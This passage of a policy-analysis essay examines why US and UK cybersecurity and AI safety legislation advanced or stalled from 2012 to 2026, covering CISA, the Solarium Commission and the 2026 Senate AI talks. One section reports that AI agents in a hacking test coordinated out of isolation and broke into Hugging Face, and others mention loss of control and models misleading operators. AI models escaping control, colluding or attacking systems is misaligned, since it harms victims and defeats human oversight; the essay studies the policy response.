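Congress's early attempts at a broad cybersecurity law failed even though the issue had plenty of attention. As first drafted, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 would have let the government set security standards for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Its sponsors made the standards voluntary to win over opponents, but the US Chamber of Commerce still objected. In August 2012, the bill got 52 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and a second attempt in November got 51. The House passed a narrower bill on sharing information about threats in 2012 and again in 2013. The White House threatened to veto both versions over privacy, and the Senate took up neither.

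The 2012 cybersecurity bill failed because of disagreement over what companies should have to do. Displacement by other issues is a poor explanation, since the Senate voted on the bill twice. In February 2013, President Obama got around the disagreement with an executive order, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote voluntary standards with industry.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which finally passed in 2015, avoided the dispute by giving companies legal protection without imposing new duties on them. For example, a bank that notices an internet address sending it malicious software can pass the address on to the government and other companies without risking a lawsuit, as long as it first removes personal information unrelated to the threat. The Senate passed its version 74 to 21 that October, a few months after the theft of the personnel records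 came to light, and Congress put the final text into December's must-pass spending bill. Congress set the law to expire in September 2025.

Congress created CISA in November 2018, mostly by renaming and reorganizing an existing Department of Homeland Security office. The legislation passed as a standalone bill because hardly anyone opposed it. Two of the five experts in Handler's article counted CISA's creation among Congress's greatest cybersecurity successes of the decade. One of them, Meg King of the Wilson Center, thought that too few people had understood the old office and that the new name focused money and energy on clearer missions.

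### The Solarium Commission and the defense bill

Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission through the defense bill for fiscal 2019 and asked it for a strategy against major cyberattacks. Its 14 members were four legislators, four senior officials and six people from outside government. Senator Angus King, one of its two chairs, said it wanted to be "the 9/11 Commission, without 9/11", meaning it hoped to bring about reform before a catastrophe. It published 82 recommendations in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic was closing much of the country.

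The commission's staff also turned more than 50 of the recommendations into draft bills (published counts range from 52 to 57). Senator Joe Manchin called this "an immensely important decision" at an August 2020 hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Findings and Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, 2024). He thought that without the drafts, much of the work might already have been sitting unused. In Kingdon's terms, the commission had proposals ready when a policy window opened.

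Congress used the defense bill for fiscal 2021 to enact recommendations from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. The Senate committee put 11 of them into its version, and senators added others on the floor because they fell outside the committee's jurisdiction. The final bill had 27 provisions carrying out 25 recommendations. President Trump vetoed it over unrelated disputes, including one about social media companies' legal protections, and the Senate overrode him by 81 votes to 13 on New Year's Day, according to Senator Angus King's *NDAA Enacts 25 Recommendations from the Bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2021). One provision created the national cyber director, a job that Manchin had described as unpopular with the administration. Trump might have blocked the position in a separate bill, but it became law as part of the defense bill despite his veto.

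Later recommendations also became law as parts of larger bills. The table uses figures from the *2022 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2022), which counts laws passed by September 2022.

| Law | Solarium recommendations it enacted |
|---|---|
| Defense bill for fiscal 2021 | 25 |
| Defense bill for fiscal 2022 | 12 |
| Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (2021) | 6 |
| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | 11 |

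These four laws enacted 54 of the 116 recommendations the commission had made by then, including those in its later papers, assuming no recommendation appears twice. About two-thirds of the 54 were enacted through defense bills. None of the four laws was mainly about cybersecurity.

Congress was about to enact 25 of the Solarium Commission's 52 legislative proposals, or 48%. FDD's *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020) called this an extraordinary degree of receptiveness. The government usually adopts about 31% of the recommendations of commissions that do not follow a disaster. But the Solarium Commission made 82 recommendations in all, and 25 of 82 is 30%, which is about average, though the commission reached that rate in less than a year. FDD, a research institute, had a stake in the result, since one of the article's two authors had been the commission's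 executive director.

Many of the provisions were modest, too. Judging by FDD's descriptions, 15 of the 27 mainly ordered a study, plan or strategy. One required a plan for restarting the economy after a huge cyberattack. The administration delivered its report late, in August 2023, and dismissed the need for more planning. Other provisions changed what the government could do. CISA gained the power to search federal networks for intruders and to issue subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable systems.

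House and Senate negotiators settled the bill's text on December 3, 2020, before the SolarWinds hack became public, so the hack cannot explain the commission's success. The pandemic may have helped. According to FDD, lawmakers who had watched the government's disorganized response to COVID-19 concluded that someone in the White House should be in charge of cyber crises. If so, the pandemic strengthened the case for a cyber director even though it was the biggest competitor for attention in 2020. This is an example of linkage between two risks that share little except a need for coordination.

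The defense bill was a less effective way to pass rules that placed duties on companies. In 2021, members of Congress tried to attach a requirement that critical infrastructure companies report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CSIS's *Cybersecurity in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* records that the final bill left it out. Representative Bennie Thompson blamed Senate Republican leaders for delaying until "the window closed", according to FCW's *Cyber in the 2022 defense bill* (2021). The requirement passed three months later as part of a spending bill. CISA then had to write the detailed rule, which it was still finalizing in September 2026, four and a half years after Congress acted.

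### Eighty committees

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission also wanted Congress to reorganize itself. Its *CSC Final Report* (2020) found that responsibility for cybersecurity was spread across "numerous committees and subcommittees", which slowed legislation and muddled oversight. The report gave no number. The usual figure is about 80, which Handler used for committees and subcommittees together. Senator Angus King said in *Testifying Before Senate Committee, King, Cyberspace Solarium Commissioners Urge Recommendations* (2020) that he had "heard as high as 80 subcommittees". The figure is therefore rough, and many of these panels probably deal with cybersecurity only occasionally.

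King said in The Hill's *Lawmakers advocate for establishment of standalone House and Senate cyber panels* that getting 25 cyber amendments into the fiscal 2021 defense bill took 180 clearances from committees, subcommittees and individual members. Overlapping jurisdiction can also make bills worse. In *Hearing of the House Rules Committee* (Langevin, 2020), Representative Jim Langevin, a member of the commission, described a dispute over three bills on power grid security. The chair of the Homeland Security Committee objected that the bills could isolate the energy sector from wider cyber defense. The chair of Energy and Commerce replied that the grid was in his committee's jurisdiction. Langevin thought both were right. Bills that involved other agencies could have gone to several more committees, so Energy and Commerce had a reason to keep them narrow.

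The commission proposed one committee on cybersecurity in each chamber, modeled on the intelligence committees that Congress created after the spying scandals of the 1970s. The new committees would write cyber laws, oversee the agencies and question nominees. Their members would have no term limits, so they could build expertise. Existing committees would keep oversight of military and intelligence operations.

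Congress did not adopt the idea, mainly because the existing committees would have lost power. "No committee wants to give up an ounce of its jurisdiction," King said. The SolarWinds hack gave the proposal new momentum, but it also made jurisdiction over cybersecurity more valuable. The Washington Times reported that the intelligence, armed services and homeland security committees were competing to review the government's response. House Democrats put Langevin in charge of a new Armed Services subcommittee on cyber and AI, which added a panel instead of removing any.

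Congress's other successes also made the change look less urgent. King compared the cyber provisions in the defense bill to an excellent batting average, and another supporter of the new committees thought the national cyber director could help make up for their absence. Ellis doubted that new committees were necessary, arguing that the existing ones could do the job if members had the political will. By 2025, Congress had shown "no appetite" for the idea, according to *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025).

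Having so many committees handle cybersecurity clearly slows legislation, but it may also keep other issues from crowding the subject out. If one chair drops cybersecurity to hold hearings on AI, dozens of other panels can still take it up. A single cybersecurity committee would be better informed, but if its chair neglected the subject for two years, others would be less likely to take it up.

### The cuts of 2025

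CISA's budget grew from $2 billion in fiscal 2020 to $2.8 billion in 2024. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the first surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release do not seem to have diverted money from the agency during that period. Its workforce then fell from about 3,400 in January 2025 to about 2,400 by December, after buyouts, early retirements, dismissals and transfers.

The White House also proposed cutting the agency's budget by nearly 17% for fiscal 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved $2.7 billion, a 5% cut. As with the health agencies, members of Congress resisted the largest funding cuts but could not stop staff from leaving in the meantime.

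The administration had political reasons for the cuts. Because CISA had worked on election disinformation, the administration accused it of straying from network security into policing online speech. In 2020, Trump had fired CISA's first director, who had publicly contradicted his claims of election fraud. The administration was also cutting jobs across the civilian government, and there is no sign that it wanted to move CISA's money or specialists to another technology risk.

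Some of the losses occurred because immigration enforcement displaced cybersecurity. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security was reassigning staff, including cybersecurity specialists, to its immigration agencies. This was easy because CISA is part of a large department that had a more urgent priority. Baumgartner and colleagues expect subsystems to be poorly insulated from decisions above them, and the reassignments are a clear example.

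Other parts of the system also shrank. In August 2025, the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a center that gave infrastructure operators monthly classified briefings on cyber threats. The administration had also abolished the advisory council that gave companies legal cover to discuss threats with officials, which made some companies more guarded. The position of national cyber director remained, and the Senate confirmed Sean Cairncross to it that August, but the director can only review agencies' cyber budgets, not move money between them.

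Each year, Ma and Montgomery grade progress on the Solarium Commission's original 82 recommendations. In 2025, the share they rated as fully implemented fell for the first time.

| Year | Fully implemented | Nearing implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 13% |
| 2022 | 31% | 28% |
| 2023 | 40% | 28% |
| 2024 | 48% | 32% |
| 2025 | 35% | 34% |

The drop is equivalent to going from 39 recommendations to 29. The grades come from a project that continues the commission's work, and Montgomery was the commission's executive director, so an official who disagreed with the commission might count some of the changes as improvements. Still, the losses behind the lower grades, such as the closed intelligence center, are documented.

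The 2015 information-sharing law expired on September 30, 2025, the day before the government shut down. Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had opposed a simple renewal because he wanted new limits on CISA's involvement with speech. The spending law that ended the shutdown in November revived the information-sharing law until January 30, 2026, and another in early February extended it to September 30, 2026.

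Nanotechnology programs continued much as before when their funding authorizations expired. The lapse of the information-sharing law mattered more because companies lost their protection from lawsuits, which gave Congress a reason to act within weeks. But an expiry date also gives opponents leverage, and Congress passed short extensions instead of settling the dispute. Ma and Montgomery therefore wanted a long-term renewal.

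Cybersecurity's institutions probably protected it from competition with other technology risks. Its main agency, CISA, grew while leaders were preoccupied with a pandemic and then with AI, as theories of agenda-setting predict for a risk with an established policy subsystem. It is impossible to know how much faster CISA might have grown without those competing risks. The same institutions gave CISA little protection from a president who wanted to shrink it, and having a name, a director and a public record may even have made it an easier target.

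### AI-enabled attacks in the autumn of 2026

CISA was still rebuilding when attackers began using AI much more widely. On December 1, 2026, it confirmed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, which are tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. The targets included federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure companies, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. The departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture had all reported cyber incidents around that time, though some may not have involved AI.

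The staff cuts did not cause the surge. Otto (2026) reported in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar warnings, all describing familiar kinds of attack that had become faster and wider in reach. The cuts could still have made the damage worse in the United States, because small utilities and local governments often need help applying basic protections, and an agency with 1,000 fewer people can help fewer of them.

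By September, CISA had begun to hire again and was preparing to bring in roughly 250 people to rebuild its core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). That was about a quarter of the number it had lost, and the new employees would need time to learn the job. CISA still had an acting director, Nick Andersen. In late October, it published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

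CISA also planned to recruit general infrastructure security experts instead of advisers who specialize in one sector, such as energy or water. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," Andersen told reporters (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). This makes sense for a depleted agency that cannot keep a specialist for every sector. It also makes displacement more likely, because generalists will tend to move to the most urgent problem, while an adviser who works only on water systems keeps working on them during an AI emergency.

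CISA was also missing from the AI task force that the White House set up that autumn. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. A rise in AI-enabled attacks should link AI and cybersecurity closely, since the two issues share a cause and many remedies. In this case, the White House directed its attention to AI into a new body that did not include the agency with the relevant contacts.

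### Britain's agency and its bill

Britain created its main cybersecurity institution without passing a law to establish it. The National Cyber Security Centre opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and combined several existing teams. It advises companies and the public and helps with serious incidents, but it is not a regulator. It seems to have had no cut comparable to CISA's, although CISA has its own founding law. Politics probably explains the difference better than legal status does. The centre had not become a party issue, and governments of both main parties have supported GCHQ.

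The UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-enabled attacks since September and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

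Legislation has been much slower. Britain's main rules on the security of essential services date from 2018. The government announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025, and the House of Commons held its first full debate on it in January 2026. Because ministers control the Commons' timetable, they did not need to attach the measure to a defense bill. Even so, Parliament did not receive a text until 16 months after the announcement.

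As introduced, the bill extended the rules to data centers and to companies that manage other organizations' computer systems. They would have to give regulators an initial report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The largest fines would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The most widely reported attacks of 2025 were on the retailer Marks & Spencer and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which had to stop production for weeks. The bill was not designed to regulate retailers or carmakers.

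## AI and the competition for legislative time

By early December 2026, the US Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI, despite months of warnings from the companies that build it. Lawmakers cited a lack of time, a lack of agreement on what to do, and opposition from President Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson. Of these reasons, only the lack of time would mean that AI had lost a competition for attention.

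### A break-in and a resignation

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. The break-in was the kind of focusing event that AI safety had lacked. It was sudden, it had a named victim, and it showed AI systems doing serious harm that nobody had asked for.

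Congress was slow to respond to the break-in. Lawmakers were away for much of the summer, and the Senate returned from a five-week break on September 14. Until the weekend before, much of the AI debate in Washington was about data centers and their electricity use (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). That was about two months after the break-in, so the break-in alone does not seem to have put AI safety high on the agenda.

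In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. People close to the Senate negotiations said his resignation was the main motive for a new bipartisan bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The same week, OpenAI emailed congressional offices asking them to pass safety legislation, and Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the attack.

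The break-in probably made Coxon's warning more believable, since AI agents had just escaped their operators' control. The timing of the resignation, days before lawmakers returned, also helped.

### Four bills and three departments

Several proposals were ready when the break-in caused alarm, and Kingdon considered ready proposals necessary for a policy window. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a draft in June, and Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had moved a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described the four main options in mid-September, all of which had sponsors from both parties.

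| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan (House) | Make large developers publish safety plans that cover catastrophic risk, and block state laws on AI development for three years | Commerce |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (Senate) | Set up a federal program to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Energy |
| Lieu and Moran (House) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the government order shutdowns | Homeland Security |
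| Thune and Klobuchar, with Cruz (Senate) | Make developers guard against catastrophic risks and report them | Not settled, but probably Commerce |

Each department would bring different expertise. Energy runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Homeland Security includes the cybersecurity agency CISA, and Commerce has the government's AI testers. Trahan wanted Commerce in charge because its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than inside the national security agencies. The choice of department also affects which committees handle the bill, so sponsors were doing something close to the "subsystem shopping" that Jacobson and colleagues saw in the states.

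The Thune-Klobuchar bill had the best chance of passing, partly because Thune was the majority leader and Ted Cruz, who was helping to write it, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the version under discussion on September 11. Developers would have a legal "duty of care" to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

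Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of these talks and wanted stricter rules. In October she published a framework, without bill text, under which NIST would set mandatory standards. Government and outside testers would then check models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### The calendar and the queue

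The House had one week in session between its summer break and the November 3 election, and the Senate had three. House leaders scheduled a vote that week on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. An AI measure could therefore get floor time if the leaders wanted it to pass.

On November 30, Congress had less than three weeks scheduled to finish its work for the year. Besides the December 11 funding deadline, Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), quoting Politico, listed the measures that leaders had to pass or wanted to:

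- the annual defense bill
- a farm bill
- nominations
- permitting reform
- college athletics
- a ban on stock trading by members of Congress

Republicans were also considering raising the federal debt limit before they lost their majorities, according to WilmerHale. The defense bill had gotten further than most. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October.

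Politico's list included no AI safety bill and no bill mainly about biosecurity or cybersecurity, so those two risks did not push AI out of the queue. Government funding and defense came first, as Jennings and colleagues would predict. But the list also included a bill on college athletics, which is hardly a core function of government, and leaders could have postponed that bill to make room for AI.

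### Was there too little time?

John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities when he talked about AI in September. But he also said he did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote", which suggests that more floor time alone would not be enough.

The Senate Commerce Committee had time to work on other subjects. On September 16 it approved a Cruz bill to restrict "jawboning", or government pressure on companies over speech, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The markup shows that the committee could meet and vote when its members had a bill before them, but not that the full Senate had a free week.

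More legislative days would probably not have been enough to pass an AI law. When some House Democrats asked to delay the recess until AI safeguards had passed, Obernolte, a sponsor of one of the main bills, doubted that extra weeks in September would produce a law. Senator John Kennedy thought an AI bill would probably be impossible even after the election, Everett and Gold reported, which suggests that the election calendar was not the main obstacle.

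A lack of time is also hard to separate from a lack of agreement, because disagreement uses up time. In three weeks of session, the Senate could have passed many uncontested AI bills but only about three disputed ones, since each disputed bill can take most of a working week. A senator may therefore be right that there is no time for a bill, even if a dispute is the reason.

"No time" is a convenient explanation because it lets lawmakers avoid blaming anyone. A Republican who gives it does not have to contradict a president who calls the danger a hoax, and a negotiator does not have to say which side refused to compromise. But the leaders who say there is no time also set the schedule. At a Senate Republican lunch on September 15, during the alarm, several senators said that AI regulation had not come up in any depth.

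The shortage of time was more real by December. A complicated bill takes months to draft, and Congress could not have started one after the election and finished it by the new year. But the shortage was partly a result of the failed September talks.

### The talks that stalled

The Thune-Klobuchar talks went from optimism to a standstill in less than three weeks:

- **September 10:** Senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
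- **September 11:** Negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.
- **September 15:** Cruz said his committee was working on a possible markup but did not know whether the parties would agree.
- **September 23:** Thune named two disputes, over mandatory testing and over the Commerce Department's power to write rules.
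- **September 29:** Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election.

Thune explained the two disputes in an interview for *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026). His text made testing models before release voluntary, while Democrats wanted to require it. Cantwell wanted the Commerce Department to have the power to write binding AI rules, which Thune feared would make the executive branch too powerful. Both disputes were about how strong the law should be, and a longer session would not have settled them unless one side conceded.

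"We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He added that any markup would have to wait until after the election. Thune's account of the talks may be partisan, since he is a Republican and negotiators have reasons to blame the other party. But Klobuchar and Cruz both acknowledged that the talks had stalled, and the disputes Thune described match Cantwell's public demands.

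Many lawmakers wanted some AI law, but the other bills also lacked enough support. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The Obernolte-Trahan draft drew criticism for blocking state laws, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

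### Opposition from the president and the Speaker

Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said of AI companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", and worried that a moratorium would help China, but conceded that Congress "may need to do something". The majority's leaders control what reaches the House floor, so Johnson's reluctance was a serious obstacle even to a bipartisan bill. Members can force a vote over the leaders' objections, but the procedure is slow and the House had one week.

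The president's opposition explains less of what happened in the Senate. Thune thought the threats were real and kept working on his bill after Trump called them a hoax. He also told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in". Trump's public position softened somewhat. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

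Trump may also have contributed to the disagreement. Thune thought Trump preferred to let companies find their own ways to secure their systems, and Thune's bill made testing voluntary. A stricter bill could have won more Democratic support but lost the president's signature. There is no public evidence that Thune chose voluntary testing for that reason, and he had favored a light approach to AI for years.

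Lack of agreement best explains why no law passed. It accounts for the lack of a Senate text, and participants described the disputes in some detail. Opposition from Trump and Johnson is the second-best explanation, and it might have stopped a bill in the House even if the senators had agreed. Lack of time made both problems worse but is the weakest of the three explanations, at least for September.

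### What changes in January

The new Congress's two-year term will help test these explanations. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Johnson will lose control of the House floor, but Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 that most contested bills need in the Senate. They will also be far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.

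The election also gave Democrats a reason to wait, since they could expect to write a stronger AI bill in the new year than they would get in December. WilmerHale's lawyers had predicted in October that a Democratic victory in both chambers would make the party more willing to postpone broad bargains. By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how to set AI rules quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026).

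The proposed select committee would bring AI issues under one panel. But Lau and colleagues noted that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, much as their predecessors did when the Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed committees for cybersecurity. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out such a panel. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

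### Biology and cybersecurity as grounds for AI rules

Officials have long justified AI rules by pointing to older dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national security, to make companies report on their most powerful models. The order defined the models of concern as those that could make it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control.

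Until officials wrote a more precise standard, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI could help people make such weapons, and required the government to try using AI to find flaws in its own software. Its biological provisions also included DNA synthesis screening.

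The order also covered discrimination, privacy, workers and consumers, but in those areas it mostly directed agencies to write guidance or limit their own use of AI. The reporting requirement applied directly to private developers, and its legal basis was national defense. Linking AI to weapons and cyberattacks therefore gave the president the legal power to require reports, as well as an argument for requiring them, though only until Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

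The same dangers were prominent in the 2026 debate. Senators Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about how to regulate AI but gave similar reasons for doing it. Cruz said that his bill with Thune and Klobuchar would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop a biological or nuclear weapon.

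Some AI proposals also included cybersecurity measures. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have extended the 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Congress had been renewing that law for a few months at a time, so the draft offered a much longer extension. It would also have put existing AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Cantwell's framework included federal help for state and local governments in defending critical infrastructure against AI-powered attacks.

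These cases match the prediction that officials will link risks that share a cause or a remedy. They are weaker evidence that linkage increased the total attention each risk received. The July break-in was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so it would have raised interest in AI and cybersecurity even if no senator had connected them. Linkage helped explain why Congress should act, but it had not produced a law by December, and the parties still disagreed about mandatory testing.

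AI measures are much easier to attach to a must-pass bill when they are presented as a matter of national security, as chip exports show. In late October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former data-center executive close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lawmakers from both parties then pushed to use the year-end defense bill to tighten limits on selling AI chips to China. Export controls need no new testing program and fit a bill about defense. Within about a month, they had a possible route to becoming law, which supporters of the AI safety bills had sought without success since the summer.

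### AI harms that fit neither category

A law focused on weapons and cyberattacks can leave out the harms that AI does to ordinary people. Fake sexual images, biased hiring software and chatbots that encourage self-harm kill far fewer people than a pandemic could, but they are already happening. A company could comply fully with a bill limited to catastrophic risk and still sell software that rejects qualified job applicants because of their race.

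Some of these harms did get attention in the autumn of 2026. Cantwell's framework addressed children's use of AI, training for workers, and AI in "consequential decisions". On the day she released it, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal became law, but the catastrophic-risk bills hadn't passed either.

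On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to advance a bill that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by himself on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz and Blackburn, both Republicans, had long quarreled over how to regulate AI. The bill failed because Cruz objected, not because biological or cyber risks displaced it.

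The greater danger is a federal law that blocks state rules on harms it does not address. The Senate draft would have limited this danger because it covered only certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons. States could presumably have kept their laws on deepfakes or hiring. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would have blocked state laws "related to AI development" for three years. That category is much broader, so the bill's effect on other harms would have depended on how courts interpreted the phrase.

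Meanwhile, states were regulating AI without a federal law. The California legislature passed two AI bills before Congress returned, and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed both by September 9. Under one, the state will designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a kill switch.

Loss of control does not fit neatly under biology or cybersecurity. After July, lawmakers could present it as a cybersecurity problem, because the agents had broken into another company's computers. That would be harder with an AI system that gradually misled its operators without hacking anything. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Cantwell's framework both listed loss of control as a separate risk. One of Cantwell's committee aides suggested that outside testers might assess it, while national security experts tested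 for weapons. A bill that mentioned only biology and cyberattacks would not assign anyone to test for loss of control.

### Britain's missing AI bill

In a July 2024 speech, the British government promised a named bill on cybersecurity but said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation on the most powerful AI models. The cybersecurity bill reached its first full debate in the House of Commons in January 2026, while the government had still not introduced an AI bill by December.

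British ministers control most of the Commons' time, so a shortage of days is an even weaker explanation for the delay there than in Washington. The two subjects could have competed earlier, while bills were being prepared, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for both, and officials who prepare one bill have less time for another. But the reported reasons for the delay were political. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration, and in June that they planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

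The cyber bill was easier to write. It extended rules in place since 2018 to more companies, so regulators and a definition of an incident already existed. An AI bill would have had to settle whom to regulate, who would regulate them, and what a developer should have to prove before releasing a model. It would also have applied mainly to American companies, while Britain was seeking good relations with Washington.

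Alarm about AI in 2026 increased the pressure for legislation but did not produce a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British legislation would therefore have to wait for negotiations that other governments can delay. Burnham was giving AI a great deal of attention by then, so the lack of a bill is poor evidence that he had neglected it.

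### Europe's early law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The original draft mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and had little on general-purpose models. When ChatGPT made those models a political issue, negotiators could add rules for them to a bill that was already halfway through the process. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

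Because Europe started early, it did not have to find legislative time for a new bill during the alarm of 2026. The early start also produced a broader law than any of the main American bills. The Act bans some uses outright, sets duties for "high-risk" uses in areas such as employment and education, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. A code of practice for the most powerful of those models calls for developers to assess four dangers: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. American senators cited the first two dangers as well, but the European law covers them alongside everyday uses of AI such as screening job applications.

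Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission had proposed the delay in late 2025, when the technical standards that companies needed were late and European leaders worried about falling behind in AI. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

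Europe therefore delayed action on everyday harms even though the law covered them. The Commission had proposed the delay before the alarm of 2026, and there were practical reasons for it, so a rival technology risk was not the cause. The same amendment did act against one everyday harm by banning AI apps that make fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026, about two months after Cruz blocked the deepfake bill in the US Senate.

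## AI and the competition for experts and money

Congress can debate AI for months without adding specialists to the agencies that would oversee it. Budget and staffing records show where specialists and money went, but rarely why. A program may shrink because managers moved its staff to AI, because the president wanted a smaller government, or because employees left for better jobs.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a good place to look for shifts of money and experts toward AI. It writes federal cryptography standards, publishes cybersecurity guidance and houses the government's AI testing center. The same managers divide one budget among all three, so money or people could easily be moved to AI from the other two.

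### NIST's budget

NIST's total budget is a poor guide to what its own staff can do. It fell from $1.46 billion in 2024 to $1.16 billion in 2025, according to NIST, then rose to $1.85 billion in 2026. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $663 million of the 2026 money was for projects picked by members of Congress. Funding for NIST's laboratory programs was $857 million in both 2024 and 2025 and $844 million in 2026, according to NIST budget slides (2026).

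The table uses figures from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Dollar amounts are in millions. A position is an authorized job, which may be vacant. Cryptography has no budget line of its own and is included under cybersecurity.

| Program | Positions 2025 | Positions 2026 | Positions 2027 (request) | Money 2025 | Money 2026 | Money 2027 (request) |
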